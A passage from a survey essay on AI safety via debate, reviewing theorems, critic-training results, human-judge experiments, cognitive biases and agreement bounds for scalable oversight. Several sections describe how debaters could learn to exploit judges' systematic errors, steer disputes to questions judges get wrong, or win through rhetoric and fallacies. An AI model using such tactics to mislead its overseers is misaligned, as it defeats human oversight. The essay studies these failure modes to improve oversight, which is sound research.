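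It is less clear whether Bob has to learn at all. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training by sampling. For each of 28 questions in coding, puzzles and formal mathematics, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost around $500 per question. They could then strengthen either player by letting it choose the best of several samples. When there was no critic and Alice chose solutions to please the judge, her accuracy on coding problems fell. Adding Bob as a critic generally raised accuracy, but letting him choose the best of ten critiques gave no measurable improvement over using the first one he generated.

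This appears to conflict with the preliminary runs of Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that did not learn was no better than having none, or worse. The difference may come from how Alice was optimized. Choosing among samples can't teach her a trick that works on every question, whereas reinforcement learning can, and a fixed Bob can't respond to it. Arcadia Alignment's test was also too small to detect modest gains from a better critic. Whether a fixed Bob is enough matters for the theorems because soundness in prover-estimator debate requires a Bob who adapts to Alice.

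To test Bob's abilities directly, Kenton and colleagues did separate training runs in which they used the true answers to set his rewards. He learned to say accurately whether Alice's solutions were right when rewarded for that, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. In the theorems, an honest Bob who knows where the error lies always wins, because he can lead the judge to a step that it decides correctly. But in this game he had only one short critique, and the judge often had to work out the right answer for itself.

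## Whether human judges behave like the judge in the theorems

Kenton and colleagues used a small language model as the judge when they trained debaters. The judge in the theorems stands for a person, whom theorists model as an oracle. This involves four assumptions about people:

1. A person's answer to a question is fixed, or else it varies at random and independently each time.
2. A dispute can end in a question small enough for a person to settle.
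3. The answer depends only on the question, whoever asks it and whatever the person heard before.
4. The right answer to the large question is whatever follows from people's answers to the small ones.

Lechner and colleagues describe a version of the last assumption that is common in work on scalable oversight, namely that people's true preferences are a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI model.

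### Ten wrong answers in a thousand

Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 small questions, and the judge would answer 10 of them wrongly. If a protocol picks one question at random, she errs 1% of the time. In a debate, the players choose the question, and they can reach any of the 1,000 in ten rounds by halving the set each time. A dishonest Bob who knows which ten questions the judge gets wrong can lead every debate to one of them and win. A dishonest Alice can confine her lie to one of the ten. An honest Bob can then point to the lie, but the judge will rule against him.

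The debaters can learn to exploit the judge's errors without knowing about them in advance. If Bob disputes true answers at random, he wins about one debate in 100 by luck, and training makes whatever he did in that debate more likely. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

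Extra judges help only with independent errors. If each judge has an independent 1% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. Voting can make shared errors more likely. When 60% of people get a question wrong, the majority of a panel of 101 gets it wrong about 98% of the time. AISI describes human biases as "highly correlated across time and across different judges".

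*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that court judges often follow consistent rules, but that different judges follow different rules and so reach different outcomes in similar cases. This variation looks like noise if a protocol draws a new judge at random for each question, but if one judge answers every question, her rule affects the results systematically, and debaters can learn it.

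Most of the debate theorems don't allow for either kind of error, because they treat the person's answers as fixed and true by definition. The noisy version of doubly-efficient debate allows for random disagreement when the plan satisfies the *K*-Lipschitz condition, but its result depends on the share of people who would say "yes", even if most are mistaken.

An ε-robust computation with ε at 1% tolerates both kinds of error, since ten wrong answers in a thousand cannot change its result, whatever caused them. But the errors have to be rare among the questions the judge is asked during the computation, which is hard to guarantee when an AI model wrote the plan and so chose the questions.

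### Letting Bob overrule the judge

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving discusses how a protocol might resist systematic error. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

In his protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the judge is asked a marked question, Bob can replace her answer with his own.

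With ε at 1%, Bob can overrule up to 10 answers out of 1,000. Suppose Alice claims that most of 1,000 studies are sound. She still wins if the judge would accept 520 of them, because Bob can reduce that number only to 510, but she loses if the judge would accept 505, because Bob can reduce that to 495. If she claims that all 1,000 are sound, she always loses, because Bob has to overrule only one answer.

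If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument still succeeds under every set of changes Bob is allowed to make. One of these sets would correct all of the judge's real mistakes, so a win for Alice is good evidence that her statement is true. A win for Bob shows only that her argument was not robust. To protect the judge, the protocol leaves some true claims unproven, as other protocols do to guard against obfuscated arguments.

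In a large debate, Bob could not write down all his marks. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. The developers restore Cliff to his saved state before each question, as in a rewindable proof, and test him on random questions to check that he stays within the limit. Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance. Irving suggests building him up gradually as the debate proceeds but doesn't know how.

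The protocol also depends on which questions are used to measure the 1% error rate. Suppose people ordinarily judge 10 million different questions and get 100,000 of them wrong. All 1,000 questions in a debate could be among those 100,000, so people who are wrong 1% of the time in ordinary life could be wrong 100% of the time in the debate. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer 99% of those correctly.

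A commenter asked how to measure ε without an independent source of right answers. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams with more expertise and time answer a sample of the questions again. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops producing useful work and then lower it a little. That would set ε near the highest value at which the protocol is still useful, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. The commenter also worried that the answers relevant to any one dispute might be so small a fraction of all answers that Bob could overrule every one of them.

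AISI lists a related open problem for prover-estimator debate: whether the estimator could block questions that exploit a systematic human bias.

### Debates judged by people

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might believe a lie before the debate starts. A debate follows a single line of argument, and the rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects.

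In the first experiments, the judge faced a different difficulty, a lack of information. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long passages. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people. The debaters could read the whole passage, while the judge saw only what they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in a similar set-up. People who judged these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

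Michael and colleagues recommended that later studies test judges with strong, inaccurate beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) did so in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged each claim before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models had references to cite. Each format produced 448 sessions.

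Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. When a consultant argued for a false answer, judges who had started out right kept their answer only 49% of the time. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

The evidence is weaker for the sceptics. Their accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, and the final difference of 4.7 points could be due to chance. Judges of both kinds were also overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always giving 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is only slightly worse than their score after debate and better than their score after consultancy.

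Carro and colleagues ran their experiments with human judges as well as language models. They collected 507 human judgements and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. But the debate group started below chance, so replacing the judges' first answers with coin tosses would also have raised accuracy, to about 50%.

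| Experiment | What the judges assessed | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Passages they could not read | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues | Passages they could not read | 88% | 60% without help |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | 70.1% | 60.0% with one adviser |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known developments | 57.6% | 48.8% with one adviser |

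Debate did better than the comparison in every row of the table, but only Khan and colleagues came close to the 90% that Barnes's team aimed for in 2019. The experiments used different questions and participants, so the table can't show how much a judge's prior beliefs matter.

For the theorems, it matters how the errors behind an average accuracy such as 70% are spread across claims. If each claim's debate convinces seven people in ten of the truth, the errors are random and the majority vote of a panel of 101 would almost always be right. If the debates convince everybody of the truth for seven claims in ten and of a falsehood for the other three, the panel would be right only 70% of the time. Rahman and colleagues held fewer than four debates per claim on average, which is too few to tell these cases apart.

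When Carro and colleagues combined judges' verdicts after debate, majority voting was right 62.5% of the time and voting weighted by confidence 65.3%. Individual judges in the same pooled data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Confident verdicts were more reliable, but judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were still wrong a quarter of the time. Carro and colleagues also cite Voudouris and colleagues, who argue that systematic judging errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the problem.

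The consultancy baseline is also fairly easy to beat, because the adviser is wrong half the time by design. It tests how well judges resist persuasion. Developers might also want to know whether a protocol improves on open consultancy, in which the model gives the answer it thinks is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a frontier model.

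### Order, rhetoric and trust in the model

An oracle's answer does not depend on how somebody argues for it. To test whether people's answers do, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty, before judges who had not read the story. In some versions, one side used more words, professional-sounding jargon or fallacies, or exploited first impressions, while the basic evidence stayed almost the same.

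Across 369 judges, these techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used them. The study was too small to show an effect for any one technique. An honest debater could benefit from the techniques too, but a debater trained to win would have a reason to use them whether or not they helped the judge find the truth.

Two features of the design make it hard to say how large the effect would be in a real debate. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six language models and shifted none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the new rhetoric. An objection might have helped, since the 30% of judges who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.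 However, people who notice manipulation may simply be better judges.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues present this as an effect of order, but they used only four stories and fixed the order within each. In two stories the truthful side always spoke first, and those stories may have been easier. Repeating the debates with the order reversed would separate the two explanations.

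Seeing a model's answer can also change a person's own answer. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After making an initial guess, participants saw GPT-4's answer and learned that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

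After 20 minutes of research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Their final accuracy was 73% with GPT-4's suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so checking its answers was no better on average than accepting them all.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people who never spoke to the model had the highest accuracy, and accuracy fell with each turn of conversation. This is probably because participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Doing so improves the joint score when the person and the model know different things, but it gives no protection when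 the model is wrong about something the person doesn't know.

A debate can avoid some of this by hiding which answer the model prefers. This may be difficult when the question is whether the model itself is trustworthy, since the judge can guess what it would say. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* showed in September 2026 that even a correct verdict does not determine what else the debate has conveyed to the judge.

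### How many messages agreement takes

The debate theorems assume that the debaters can predict the judge's opinions. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) instead starts with people and AI agents who hold different beliefs and have to reach agreement by exchanging messages.

Each task has *D* possible situations and a function that gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with their own probabilities for the situations and revise them after each message. They agree when their expected scores differ by at most a tolerance *a*, except with a small probability *b*. For one person, one AI agent and one task, Nayebi proves that the number of messages needed is at most on the order of

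*D* + 1/(*a*²*b*²)

Suppose they want to agree on how fair a contract with 30 optional clauses is likely to be, without knowing which clauses it will contain. There are about a billion possible drafts. If *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000, so the bound is about a billion messages, ignoring constant factors. Nearly all of that comes from finding common starting beliefs. If the two had started with the same probabilities, an earlier theorem by Aaronson would have given a bound of about 1,000 messages, however many drafts there were.

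For *M* tasks and *N* agents, the bound becomes

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(*a*²*b*²)

These are upper bounds, so they don't show that agreement must take so long. Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which rule out any general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. The results already assume fully rational agents with unlimited computing power. When Nayebi limits the agents' computing power and adds noise to their messages, they still reach agreement with high probability, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of situations, tasks and agents.

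The analysis suggests that an AI model cannot learn everyone's opinions about everything by asking, unless those opinions have structure that makes them easier to learn. Real opinions probably have such structure, and a model trained on a lot of human writing may also start with beliefs much closer to people's than in the worst case.

Agreement is also a weaker goal than a correct verdict. Nayebi's definition is met whether the model learns the person's accurate view or the person gradually adopts the model's mistaken one. Recchia and colleagues' participants moved towards agreement with GPT-4 even when it was wrong. Nayebi in turn criticises debate for requiring the human oracle to be correct and unbiased.

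### Whether suitable small questions exist

Defenders of debate can reply that the judge in the theorems has to be reliable only on the small question at the end, not on a whole contract or mystery, and that the protocol can be designed to reach questions she can judge reliably. UK AISI similarly describes scalable oversight as reducing hard problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon". The experiments with human judges don't refute this reply, because in all of them the judge ruled on the original question.

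Some results support the reply. In the detective stories, judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. A question about a footprint may be easier to settle than one about a motive. But Liu and colleagues did not assign judges to focus on physical evidence or motives, so better judges may have chosen to focus on physical evidence.

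Recchia and colleagues' study gives more direct evidence that useful small questions exist. Experts examined six suggestions GPT-4 had made for checking each of its 12 wrong answers. In every case, they thought at least one suggestion would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer, but only 39% of the suggestions met that standard. Somebody therefore has to pick out the useful question, which is Bob's role. He would also need to make it easier, since many of the suggested questions would have taken a long time to research.

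In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), experts marked individual sentences in language models' answers on law and medicine as correct or flawed. The experts judged that all 40 law answers and 212 of the 220 surgery answers were based on unambiguous questions. The share was lower for a set of difficult medical exam questions (222 of 319) and for Lojban (120 of 192). So in some subjects, unclear questions make a large part of the material unsuitable before anyone asks which sentence is wrong.

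These figures show that experts can often judge a long answer one sentence at a time. They don't show that a layperson could, or that experts would be as reliable on sentences that a debater had chosen to mislead them. When the researchers tested models on the sentences, they left out any on which most experts had not agreed, and those may be the ones a dishonest debater would choose. The study of court judges suggests that some legal questions, however small, get different answers depending on which judge hears them.

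Research poses a further problem because its conclusions often depend on how several pieces of evidence fit together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a post based on the paper about AI safety research, argues that dividing a vague research task into easier parts may fail because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. A judge who is right about each of three studies must still decide whether they are independent, which may be no easier than the original question. Irving adds that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, and this shared bias would affect the research that many organisations plan to oversee in this way.

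None of these experiments asked judges an ethical question. Accuracy on such questions would be hard to measure because there is no agreed list of right answers. Researchers could follow the suggestion for estimating ε and compare people's quick verdicts with those they reach after long reflection and discussion, which would show how often a quick verdict is a mistake by the person's own standards. But if people still disagree about whether a clause is fair after reflecting at length, the theorems apply only once somebody has decided whose answers the oracle should give.
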